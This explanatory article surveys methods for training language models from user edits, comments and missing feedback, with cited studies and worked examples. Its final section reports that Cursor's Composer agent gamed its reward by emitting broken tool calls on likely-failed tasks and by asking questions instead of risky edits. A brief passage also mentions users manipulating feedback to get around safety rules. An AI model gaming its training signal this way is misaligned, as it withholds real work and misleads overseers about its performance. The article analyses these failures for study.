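One study used records of 16 students using a search engine to test the assumption that users' corrections improve a system's output. Moving the results a student had clicked to the top improved the ranking for about 60% of queries and worsened it for about 10%. This is encouraging, although a click is a much simpler correction than a rewritten paragraph.

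Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* by training on edit pairs with DPO. On three standard tasks, models of 124 million to 13 billion parameters learned faster from edit pairs than from the usual comparisons of two outputs from the same model, even when the feedback was weak or noisy. The researchers attribute the advantage to users guiding the search for better outputs. Unlike an approved output, an edit can contain a sentence that the model would almost never have produced.

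Edits can also improve a model's outputs without changing its weights. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, called CIPHER. After each substantial edit, CIPHER asks a language model to describe the preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points" or "informal". For a new task, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar past tasks, merges them and adds the result to the prompt. The user can read the description and correct it, which is hardly possible with a change to billions of weights.

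Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries and emails, using GPT-4 to simulate a user with hidden preferences. Over 200 rounds of each task, CIPHER had the lowest total edit cost of the methods they compared. While setting up the simulation, they found that GPT-4 always made changes when simply asked to edit a draft, even if the draft already satisfied the preferences. They therefore had it first check whether the draft needed editing.

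### How close do users get to the ideal text?

Misra and colleagues used similar tasks to compare the three ways of training on edits, and also analysed them mathematically. They write *q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) for the probability that a user turns *y* into *y′*. Their ideal policy, π\*, minimises the expected edit cost plus a penalty for departing from the initial model. They then assume that

*q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) / *q*(*y* | *x*, *y′*) = π\*(*y′* | *x*) / π\*(*y* | *x*).

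If the ideal policy gives the short email nine times the probability of the padded one, users must turn the padded email into the short one nine times as often as the reverse. Users may therefore sometimes make a draft worse, as long as they improve drafts more often. The second assumption is that a user has a probability of at least γ of producing the best response, whatever draft she starts with.

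Editing therefore brings the texts closer to the ideal, but not all the way. Let *D* be the distance between the initial model and the ideal policy, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Users' edits close at least a fraction γ of that distance, leaving at most (1 − γ)*D*. If *D* is 0.6 and γ is 0.3, the remaining distance is at most 0.42. A model that imitates the edited texts perfectly will be just as far from the ideal as they are, and collecting more edits of the same kind only helps it copy those texts more exactly. Imitation works well when γ is close to 1, or when the initial model was already nearly ideal.

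A developer can get closer by repeating the imitation in rounds, each time collecting fresh edits of the newest model's outputs. Misra and colleagues prove that the distance shrinks by the same factor each round, apart from sampling error. In the example, it would fall from 0.6 to about 0.10 after five rounds. Their proof assumes that each round collects roughly twice as many edits as the last, because the remaining errors are smaller and harder to measure.

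Preference learning depends much less on how far users get in improving the text. Under the first assumption, the chance that one text is the edited version and the other the original depends on the difference in their expected edit costs, which is the kind of relationship DPO assumes. Even a small edit then indicates the right direction, so with enough data DPO can approach the ideal policy. However, the pairs must cover the kinds of output the trained model might produce, which is easier if the model stays close to its starting point.

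Learning from cost needs neither assumption about how people edit. But it requires the initial model to produce ideal outputs often enough for their costs to appear in the data, and the cost to be simple to predict, for instance as a weighted sum of a few features. According to the analysis, it is the best choice when these conditions hold, users stop editing well short of the ideal, and the edit pairs cover the possible outputs poorly.

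### Strong and weak editors

In the experiment, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters wrote the drafts, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model played the user. The team collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each of two simulated users. The "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy every hidden preference, while the "weak" user edited for only some of them, chosen at random. Each trained model then wrote 200 new drafts for the strong user. The table gives the average amount of editing per word of the draft, which can exceed 1 if the user adds a lot of text.

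| Training method | Summaries, strong editor | Summaries, weak editor | Emails, strong editor | Emails, weak editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for imitation mostly matched the theory. On summaries, imitation cut the cost by over 40% when trained on the strong user's edits, but hardly at all when trained on the weak user's. The email results showed the same pattern, but the difference was small.

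The results for DPO are harder to interpret. On emails, it did equally well with either editor. On summaries with a strong editor, it did worse than no training, which the theory does not explain. Its advantage over imitation on summaries with a weak editor is also uncertain, because imitation's score had a standard deviation of 0.19 across three runs. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the user at test time, the two methods scored almost the same on those summaries (0.77 for imitation and 0.78 for DPO), though DPO kept its lead on emails.

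Adding the two losses gave by far the best summaries. A plausible reason is that the imitation loss prevents DPO from making the edited text less likely. But with a weak email editor, the combination was no better than the untrained model. The last method in the table keeps the imitation, DPO and combined models separate, tries each on new tasks, and gradually shifts towards the one whose outputs need the least editing. It was never the best method, but it never trailed the best by more than about 0.16. The largest gap was also about 0.16 for the added losses, compared with 0.58 for imitation and 0.87 for DPO.

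No human edited anything in these tests, and Misra and colleagues did not test learning from cost because it was difficult to implement. The DPO and combined models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the team cut off outputs from every method once they began repeating 200 characters. Without this trimming, the costs for those models could have been quite different. The team also chose training settings according to the probability that each model gave to held-out edits. Imitation maximises the probability of edits, so this procedure may have picked poor settings for DPO.

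### Flaws too small to fix

The weak user picks preferences at random, so every preference appears in some of the edits. But a busy person may leave the same small flaws in place every time. Suppose that fixing a flaw saves her the equivalent of *v* minutes of time or trouble later, and that the fix takes *e* minutes. She makes it only if *v* is greater than *e*. The fix could take 2 minutes if she has to copy the text into another program and 0.5 minutes if she can type directly into the draft.

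| Value of fixing the flaw | Effort of 2 minutes | Effort of 0.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | She leaves it, and the log shows no edit | She fixes it and gains 0.5 minutes |
| 3 minutes | She fixes it and gains 1 minute | She fixes it and gains 2.5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | She fixes it and gains 8 minutes | She fixes it and gains 9.5 minutes |

With the harder interface, the draft with the 1-minute flaw has an edit cost of 0, just like a flawless draft. Imitation makes the flaw more likely, because the final text contains it. The draft has no effect on preference learning, because the "better" and "worse" versions are identical and the bracket in the DPO loss is always 0. Learning from cost gives the flawed draft the best possible score.

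Suppose that 60 of every 100 drafts have a 1-minute flaw, 30 have a 3-minute flaw and 10 have a 10-minute flaw. With the harder interface, users edit the 40 drafts with larger flaws and leave the other 60 alone. If the developer trains the model until nobody edits anything, those 60 small flaws can remain, and users still lose 60 minutes per 100 drafts even though the recorded amount of editing is 0. With the easier interface, the same users would have edited all 100 drafts, and the small flaws would have appeared in the data.

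Edit cost can even rank drafts in the wrong order. Suppose a draft has five flaws, each of which would lose the user 1 minute if left in but take 2 minutes to fix. She leaves them all in, so she loses 5 minutes and the edit cost is 0. Another draft has one flaw that would lose her 3 minutes if left in but takes 2 minutes to fix, so she fixes it. She loses only 2 minutes on this draft, yet it gets the worse score.

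Small flaws may also disappear from the data as the model improves. Suppose a user spends 1.5 of the 2 minutes opening and rereading the draft, and 0.5 making the fix. If she has already opened a draft to fix a 10-minute flaw, she will also fix a 1-minute flaw, because that takes only another half minute. Once training has removed the 10-minute flaws, she no longer opens the draft, so the 1-minute flaws go unrecorded.

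The theoretical guarantees don't solve the problem of unfixed flaws. Misra and colleagues define the ideal policy by its expected edit cost, so a flaw that nobody fixes doesn't count against a policy. In the coactive bound, an unfixed flaw of size *g* requires an exception ξ of α*g*. The bound divides this exception by α, which gives *g* again, so the bound on the shortfall never falls below the average size of the unfixed flaws.

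Much the same would apply to code. Cursor measures whether its agent's edits persist in the codebase, which is roughly the reverse of measuring how much users change them. But clumsy code can persist for years if it works well enough.

This model of effort is deduced from how people might reasonably behave, and none of the experiments described here varied the effort of editing. But Gröner and Chiou (2026) give some reason to take it seriously in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. They asked people to adapt ten AI-written summaries for either children or busy managers. Of the 46 people who finished in a credible time, 16 made no changes to the first summary. Gröner and Chiou assumed that this summary always needed editing and excluded those 16 people for not taking the task seriously, whereas a deployed product would have logged their unedited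 summaries as perfect drafts.

The remaining participants also rated each summary's suitability before editing it. The correlation between the rating and the amount of editing was −0.32, so differences in rating account for only about a tenth of the variation in a person's editing. People tended to edit a summary more when they rated it less suitable, but the amount of editing on a single draft is a weak indicator of how good they thought it was.

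### Starting from the model's words

Even when Ana edits a draft, she starts from the assistant's wording. If she had written to Sam unaided, she might have sent just "Meeting's now Thursday!" Psychologists call this pull towards a starting point anchoring. Because of it, an edited text may improve on the proposal and still differ a good deal from what the user would have written herself.

What the model learns depends on how Ana decides to stop editing. Suppose the model writes 150-word emails and Ana would naturally write 60 words. If each edit takes her a third of the way, she cuts the first draft to 120 words. After the model learns to write 120, she cuts to 100, then to about 87, and repeated imitation slowly approaches 60. But if she accepts anything up to 100 words, she cuts the draft to 100, and the model gets no closer to 60 than that. Preference learning could instead make the emails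 shorter than 60 words, because comparing the draft with the edit shows that 100 words is better than 150 but not where to stop.

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, criticise PRELUDE on related grounds. A simulated user who accepts a draft incurs no edit cost, whether the draft satisfies 65% of her preferences or all of them, so PRELUDE does not reward improvements to an acceptable draft. The draft also influences the user's final text. When the researchers gave models different portions of the true preferences, edit cost had a correlation of only −0.43 with the accuracy of those preferences, partly because edit cost varied widely between drafts written from identical instructions.

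PROSE learns from a task in which the user and the model write independently, rather than from edits. It writes a draft from its current description of the user's preferences, compares the draft with the user's own text, and revises the description until the two texts match or it reaches a limit. It then checks each part of the description against other samples of the user's writing and removes the parts they don't support. In tests, PROSE beat CIPHER by 33%. The user was again a language model, so these tests cannot measure how strongly a draft anchors a person.

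Gröner and Chiou's study is more informative about people, although it has no unaided writing for comparison. Their participants often cut sentences and left the rest unchanged. Summaries edited for children averaged 88 tokens when people edited them and 157 when GPT-4o did. Gröner and Chiou interpret this as satisficing, or settling for the first acceptable version. The task itself encouraged this, because they had told participants not to take too long over each summary, but people with a full inbox are under similar time pressure.

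These habits made the edits harder to learn from. In the simulation, two methods of learning from earlier edits outperformed a baseline after a single example. One put past edit pairs into the prompt, and the other kept a written list of inferred preferences. With human editors, the first method produced no significant improvement. The second did, but only in a group of eight people who seemed tired and had mostly deleted sentences, and Gröner and Chiou do not trust the result. In one case, the model correctly inferred that the user had greatly shortened the summary, but it did not write shorter summaries afterwards because the inferred preference did not specify a length.

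The study had only 30 participants and used simplified methods, so it can't show that learning from real edits fails. But it suggests that results from simulated editors, including those of Misra and colleagues, overstate how well such learning works. A language model edits thoroughly and consistently, which makes the preferences behind its edits easy to infer.

A developer could avoid anchoring by training the model on text that users wrote without help, such as old emails, if the users agree to share it. Asking users to write new samples from scratch would defeat much of the purpose of an assistant.

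### Edits that add information the model never had

In the example, Ana's request mentioned Thursday, so the model could have got the day right. Suppose she had written only "tell Sam the meeting has moved" and had learned the new day by phone. Her edited email would look the same, but training the model to imitate it would teach it to name a day that its input doesn't contain.

Edit cost also rewards guessing. If all five weekdays are equally likely, a model that names one at random is right 20% of the time, and Ana replaces 0.8 words on average. If the model leaves the day blank, she fills in one word every time. The blank is safer because she is less likely to overlook it than a wrong day, but it has a higher edit cost.

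Doctors often make edits to clinical notes that the available information does not support. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters from a product that drafts notes from recorded conversations. A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing at least one such edit. One author checked 20 cases and judged 80% of the flags correct, which gives an estimate of about 46% of notes. With so few checks, the true share could plausibly be between a third and a half. These edits may still be correct, because the doctor may have examined the patient or spoken to a colleague after the recording ended.

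Jeong and colleagues couldn't release the real edits, so they built a substitute from public hospital records. Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match the content and style of the summaries clinicians had written. Training the models to imitate the edited drafts made their summaries more like the clinicians' but less accurate. For the Qwen model, a score for overlap in medical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while factual accuracy, rated from 1 to 5, fell from 3.39 to 1.94. A developer who compared the outputs only with the clinicians' summaries would have seen the improvement and missed the loss of accuracy.

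They then filtered the edits instead of discarding whole notes. A second process split each edit pair into single changes, checked each change against the patient's earlier notes, and reversed the clinical changes that those earlier notes did not support. Models trained on the filtered versions kept much of the improvement and were generally about as accurate as before training. When the team removed only some of the unsupported edits, accuracy improved steadily as the share removed increased, with little loss of the other gains.

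Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries for ten patients. In 80% of cases, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the untrained model in 90% of cases. The sample is small, but the difference is large and consistent with the automated scores.

The filter was worse at identifying changes that reflected one clinician's taste, such as bullet points instead of paragraphs. It agreed with experts on only 52% of these judgements, and the experts often disagreed among themselves. Removing the changes it classed as personal also reduced the improvement in two of the three models. A written reason could sometimes show whether everyone would want a change, which the edit alone does not show.

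GPT-5.5 was not under pressure to save effort, and it edited each draft towards a summary that a clinician had written without seeing the draft. The simulated edits therefore contain little of the satisficing or anchoring that Gröner and Chiou describe, so real edits may improve a model less. Unsupported additions would still be a risk, and filtering them out requires the information the model had when it wrote the draft. A company that logs only the draft and the final text cannot check whether an added fact was available to the model.

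## Does asking for reasons improve what is learned?

Ana's assistant drafts another message: "Hi Sam, the client meeting is on Tuesday. Don't be late." She presses Reject. She may have done so because the meeting is on Thursday, because the second sentence is too curt for a colleague, or because the email is fine but she wants to tell her manager first. The log contains the same 0 in each case.

A reason for rejecting a drafted email shows which features of it should change. "It's Thursday" means that one word is wrong. "Too curt" is about the tone of a sentence, and probably applies to other emails to colleagues but not to a final demand for payment. "Not yet" is an objection to the timing, so training the model to write a different email would be a mistake. If these three causes of rejection are equally likely, naming the right one provides log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of information, while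 a decision to approve or reject provides at most 1 bit.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much different amounts of explanation help a model repair an answer. They planted errors in answers to hard technical questions, for instance by reversing a logical condition, and had two models revise the answers using feedback written by a language model. The table gives the share of errors fixed. Its two middle rows are based on a smaller sample.

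| Feedback given | Larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) | Smaller model (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The smaller model improved most when the comment explained how to fix the error, so asking reviewers what the output should say may help more than asking what was wrong with it. But these models could read the comment as they revised, whereas training has to improve the next first draft, which the model writes before anyone has commented.

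### Rewriting the output and imitating the rewrite

One way to train on comments, which Scheurer and colleagues used in 2023, is to give a model the request, the rejected output and the comment, and ask it for a revision. The developer then fine-tunes the model to produce the revision from the request alone. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks when turkey stock is done. The first answer ignores her slow stovetop simmering and her mix of bones. The feedback points this out and asks for signs of doneness, and the revision covers all three.

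Removing the comment from the prompt can also teach the model to guess at preferences the prompt doesn't state. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A model that imitates the revised recipe may start giving vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. The researchers had a language model pick out the comments that would apply to anyone asking the same question, and it picked only 47.9% of them. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the 165 judgments she checked.

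*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* directly compares training with and without users' complaints, and its benchmark results are mixed. The researchers collected real conversations in which users had complained, and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, given either the request alone or the request, the old answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 conversations per condition. Using the complaints raised MT-Bench scores in three of four comparisons, by 0.15 to 0.55 on a ten-point scale, and made almost no difference in the fourth. On the harder WildBench, it lowered scores in all four, by 4 to 20 points.

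The researchers suggest that WildBench's requests already spell out what the user wants, and that a model trained to infer unstated wishes follows such requests less closely. The judging bias that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found could also contribute. In real conversations where only the larger model's informed revision had fixed the problem, their AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time. But the same GPT-4 judge scored both benchmarks, so a general bias against informed answers doesn't easily explain why those answers did better on one of them.

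Critiques have helped more on puzzles with checkable answers. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempt a problem, read a critique by a much larger model, and try again. They then trained the model to make the second attempt more or less likely when it sees only the original problem, weighting the change by the second attempt's reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If 30% of first attempts are correct, a correct revision gets a weight of 0.7 and an incorrect one gets −0.3. Training therefore makes incorrect revisions less likely, which limits the damage from a misleading critique.

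On puzzles about who is lying, this raised first-attempt accuracy to 80.2%, compared with 37.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning without critiques. Rewarding both attempts without this extra step gave 35.2%, because the model learned to use critiques but still needed them just as much. On a set of competition maths problems, the gain was only from 52.6% to 54.8%. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence saying whether the answer was correct, the method did worse. This is the clearest evidence that the content of the critique matters, though no person wrote any of the critiques.

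### Adding the reason to preference data

A developer who already has pairs of outputs can attach a reason to each pair. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, add a term to the DPO loss:

loss = DPO loss − γ log π(*r* | *x*, *y′* is better than *y*),

where *r* is the reason and γ sets its weight. The new term trains the model to explain the choice when it sees both outputs and knows which one won. After training, the model answers requests as usual, without reasons.

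A model trained with reasons beat the starting model about 60% of the time after 3,000 pairs, while plain DPO needed 9,000 to do as well. On one dataset, the model trained with reasons also gave answers less than a fifth as long. The reasons had to match the pairs. When Just and colleagues shuffled them, the model won fewer than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the original reasons, and when they reversed the reasons' meaning, it won 10%. Plain DPO did far better against a model trained with reasons, so a wrong reason can be much worse than none. Language models wrote all the reasons, and GPT-4o judged the results.

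Reasons written by people worked less well when used to train a model to explain its verdict before giving it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators working through the data vendor Scale AI compared about 7,000 pairs of answers and explained their choices. A 70-billion-parameter model trained to write an explanation and then a verdict scored 88.1 on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better answer. The same model trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0. The version that wrote explanations did better on subtle comparisons between chat answers (82.2 against 80.0) but worse on maths and coding (84.9 against 90.9).

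The two results may not conflict. Just and colleagues use reasons only during training, whereas Wang and colleagues' model has to write a reason before each verdict, and a mistake in that reason can lead to the wrong choice. People's explanations probably also vary more than a single model's. *PALMs* (2026), which trains models to predict the preferences of different countries' populations, describes a way to limit this problem. It keeps the reasons in the context during DPO but excludes their words from the loss, because several reasons are equally plausible for any choice and the model would otherwise overfit to arbitrary ones.

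### Turning the comment into scores

A comment can also be converted into numbers. "Wrong day, otherwise fine" might become a score of 0 for accuracy and 1 for tone on Ana's rejected email. It could also become −1 for the word "Tuesday" and 0 for every other word, so that reinforcement learning lowers the probability of that word alone. Either version is more precise than a single 0 for the whole email, but both omit the correction "Thursday", even if Ana typed it.

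Collecting separate scores doesn't necessarily produce a more accurate reward model overall. Wang and colleagues' annotators also rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model trained on all five ratings scored 92.4 on RewardBench, compared with 93.0 for one trained on helpfulness alone. The separate ratings still help developers understand why an answer scored badly.

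In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) instead trained a reward model on the full text of the comments. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1, standing in for a human expert, reviewed them and scored them out of 100. Ye and Benton trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to reproduce the reviews and scores, then used it as the reward model to train the story-writing model. They trained another reward model on only the scores, using the same number of stories.

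The reward model trained only on scores failed within 200 training steps, and failed again after each update with fresh scores. The writer's rewards from it kept rising while Opus's own scores for the stories fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation. With the reward model trained on reviews, the writer gained 39 points, as much as it did when Opus scored every story directly. In a smaller test, written feedback without scores worked as well as complete reviews.

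This large difference suggests that a reward model is harder to exploit if it has learned why a story is good. But the model trained on reviews also writes an assessment before it scores, so some of its advantage may come from the extra reasoning. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice and made this comparison only for stories.

### Learning from the model that has seen the comment

A chat user often gives a reason without any request for one, by typing "I said YES or NO only". Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use such follow-up messages without writing revisions or training a reward model. They take the original output *y* and have the same model calculate the probability of each token twice, once with the user's next message *o* in the prompt and once without it. The training signal for token *i* is

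*Aᵢ* = log [π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) / π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎)],

where *y*₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before it. Training makes a token more likely if *Aᵢ* is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If Ana replies "It's Thursday", the probability of "Tuesday" might drop from 0.6 to 0.03, so its signal would be log(0.03/0.6), or about −3. The probability of "Sam" would hardly change, so its signal would be near 0. In the researchers' own examples, a request for a more formal email gave "Hey" and "Quick" strongly negative signals. When the user changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, the signal was close to zero throughout.

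Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations filtered for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision. All five of its benchmark scores rose, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. With 14,000 unfiltered conversations, the largest gain was 1.4 points, and the score for hard technical questions fell by 0.6. The gains are modest, but the messages came from people who were using a free chatbot for their own purposes and had agreed to share their logs. Older GPT models had written the answers, so data from Qwen3-8B's own conversations might work better. The experiment compares the model before and after training, so it can't separate the effect of users' explanations from the effect of the simple signal that they were unhappy.

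*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which the model takes feedback as input, whether praise or criticism, and learns to produce outputs that match it. The developer then asks the model for outputs that would earn praise, collects new feedback on them and repeats the process.

Cursor trained a later version of its coding agent with a method close to that of Kleine Buening and colleagues. *Introducing Composer 2.5* calls it "targeted textual feedback", but Cursor constructs the hints, not users. In one example, the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and carries on with hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a reminder listing the available tools at the point of the mistake, which makes the model less likely to choose the missing tool. It then trains the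 model, on that turn only, to move towards those new probabilities when the reminder is absent.

Cursor also used the method for coding style and communication, though it has not published a comparison with and without it. A developer could write similar hints from users' comments, so that Ana's comment "Too curt" would affect the sentence she disliked rather than the whole email.

### Free text or a menu of reasons?

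A menu of reasons is quick to answer and easy to count, and its categories can be used directly in training. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of simulated robot journeys and asked which they preferred and why, with tags such as "safe clearance" and "smoothness". A small network learned from 350 such answers to predict both the choice and the tags. Both predictions use the same internal features, so the tags push the network to represent clearance and smoothness. Robots trained with the tags did better than those trained on choices alone, but so did robots whose reward model was trained without tags and with a penalty for large or erratic rewards. The tags may have helped mainly by stabilizing a model trained on very little data.

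A menu of reasons can record only the causes its designer foresaw. Suppose that out of 100 rejected emails, 50 have a wrong fact, 30 have the wrong tone and 20 are premature, but the menu offers only "inaccurate" and "wrong tone". If users split the premature emails evenly between the two, the log will have 60 "inaccurate" labels and 40 "wrong tone" labels, and 10 of those 40 will be on emails whose tone was fine. Adding "other" would prevent this mislabeling, but the developer still wouldn't learn that timing was the problem.

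Free text can reveal such causes. In *DesignPref* (2025), 13 professional designers wrote 1,378 reasons for preferring one app screen to another, which the researchers then grouped into six themes. One theme, the clarity of icons, came from dialler and camera screens, and a menu written in advance could easily have omitted it. A developer could collect free text for a while and then build a menu from the common themes.

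Limiting how much annotators can write also seems to lose information. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) allowed them only one or two sentences. Their reasons averaged 215 characters and mentioned fewer qualities of the answers than those in the earlier dataset by Wang and colleagues, where reasons had no such limit and averaged 483 characters. The two projects used different tasks, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

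How much information is lost when people choose reasons from a menu depends on the kind of error. Just and colleagues found that models learned faster from general reasons, such as clarity or conciseness, than from detailed ones, perhaps because general reasons apply to many examples. A menu works well for general reasons, but it can't list every specific correction, such as changing the day to "Thursday". In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, the correction itself helped the most.

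### Who gives reasons, and are they the real ones?

Writing a reason takes far longer than clicking. The designers in *DesignPref* spent about three hours each, or roughly 100 seconds per reason, and earned $15.55 an hour. Even with pay, only 13 of the 20 invited designers took part. Few users of a deployed product would spend 100 seconds explaining why they rejected a four-line email. Most of the ChatGPT users in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey had never written any feedback. Companies don't appear to publish how often people fill in a comment box when it appears.

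Users who give reasons may have different complaints from those who don't. Suppose that, of the same 100 rejections, a comment follows 40% of the wrong facts, 10% of the tone problems and 5% of the premature emails. The developer receives 24 comments, 20 of them about facts. Wrong facts then seem to cause 83% of rejections when they really cause half, and collecting more comments in the same way won't correct this. Asking a random sample of users would help if most of them reply.

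Follow-up messages take little extra effort, because the user writes them to get a better answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* annotated 34 conversations with a free chatbot and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them, counting rephrased requests. But someone who gives up and leaves sends no follow-up. Kleine Buening and colleagues couldn't use about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations available to them because those had no follow-up.

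Some users who write feedback are trying to get the model to misbehave. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports that in a second set of conversations, from a site where people test chatbots, many of the requests followed by praise were attempts to get around the model's safety rules. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method doesn't distinguish honest feedback from manipulation, so users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour in the same way.

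A developer can also make do with fewer reasons. In one of Ye and Benton's smaller tests, a reward model that started with 3,000 reviews and received 1,500 more at each update recovered about 80% of the possible improvement. Scoring every story directly took on the order of 100,000 reviews. However, the reward model's reviews covered randomly chosen stories and came from an AI model rather than from people, who can get bored.

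A stated reason may also be a justification that the user made up after deciding. Ana might reject an email because she is in a hurry and then type "too wordy", even if she has no settled view about its length. None of the experiments described here tested whether people's reasons were the true causes of their choices. The results of Just and colleagues suggest that a reason can be useful even if it isn't the true cause, since their explanations came from language models that hadn't made the choices. A plausible explanation can still point to a real difference between two outputs. But if Ana's real objection was the timing, training on "too wordy" would shorten her emails without improving their timing.

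One way to test a reason is to act on it. Song and colleagues do this for puzzles, giving a revision a high weight only if it turns out to be correct. If Ana rejects an email draft as "too wordy", the assistant could shorten it and show it to her again. If she still rejects it, wordiness was at most part of her reason. But this test requires another answer from Ana, who may already be tired of giving them.

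## What happens when an output is blocked, overwritten or never recorded?

If Ana closes her laptop without answering, the assistant's draft gets no approval, rejection, edit or comment. The developer can leave the draft out of the training data or label it anyway. Leaving it out can still affect what the model learns, because in reinforcement learning a missing record can benefit the model more than an honest failure. Cursor ran into this problem while training its coding agent, Composer.

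### Two gaps in Composer's rewards

Cursor trains models like Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing the agent is not, so Jackson and colleagues also train on real users' responses. They reported on this five-hour training loop in March 2026. In the A/B test, edit persistence and user satisfaction improved, and latency fell by 10.3%. The rewards are so noisy that each update needs a large batch of data, even when the data come from the current version of the model.

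Composer works by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to emit invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never received a negative reward.

Suppose, as a simplification, that success earns 1 and failure earns −1. If Composer has a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A broken call has no effect on training, which is equivalent to a reward of 0, so it is the better choice. If the chance of success is 90%, an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average and is better than a broken call. The broken call is better whenever the chance of success is below 50%, which fits Cursor's observation that the problem arose on tasks Composer was likely to fail.

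A broken call can become more likely even if training never rewards it. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, so when training makes a failed attempt less likely, the lost probability goes to other outputs, including the broken call. Training doesn't correct this because examples of the broken call are missing from the data. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. In the simple version, a broken call then gets a reward of −1, which is worse than what any attempt with some chance of success gets on average.

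The same filter would have had the opposite effect if the model had been fine-tuned only on approved outputs. A model fine-tuned this way is never trained to imitate an output that has no record, so the output becomes rarer, just as if users had rejected it. A developer who switches from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning and keeps an old filter for malformed records may therefore reverse the filter's effect.

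Composer's other failure was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, just as the reward for Cursor's autocomplete favours showing nothing over showing a suggestion that is unlikely to be accepted. But Composer's incentive to ask instead of edit never reversed, and its editing rate would have dropped sharply without a correction. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

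Jackson and colleagues blame a quirk in the reward function that they don't describe. Perhaps edits could lose reward but not gain it. If questions and kept edits earn 0 and undone edits earn −1, an edit with a 95% chance of being kept earns −0.05 on average, so asking a question is better whenever the user might undo the edit. Or perhaps the training system scored each edit relative to the average edit. Suppose Composer makes four kinds of edit equally often, and users keep them 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The average is 75%, so the two riskiest kinds score below zero and Composer replaces them with questions. The average of the remaining edits is 85%, so the 80% kind now scores below zero too. Both explanations are guesses, but either would keep pushing the editing rate down.

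A common measure of quality could have hidden this failure. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe Cursor's "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's proposed code changes that remain in the codebase after fixed intervals. Suppose an agent makes 80 routine edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 40%. Users keep 80 of the 100 edits, so the Keep Rate is 80%. If the agent asks questions instead of making the risky edits, the rate rises to 90%, although the number of kept edits falls to 72. Withholding suggestions can raise the accept rate for autocomplete in the same way. If Cursor calculated the persistence figure in its A/B test like the Keep Rate, avoiding risky edits would have improved it. Counting kept edits per request would reveal the drop.

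Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in a live product, because real users are stricter than a benchmark. This is true only when users' reactions affect the reward. Someone who asked for a bug fix and got a broken tool call was probably annoyed, but Cursor had discarded the example, so that reaction could not affect the reward.

### What should silence count as?

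Some developers label a lack of response as a rejection. To reproduce Cursor's autocomplete training, RLinf modified Continue, an open-source coding assistant. The modified version reports an acceptance if the user presses Tab, and a rejection if she makes some other edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds.

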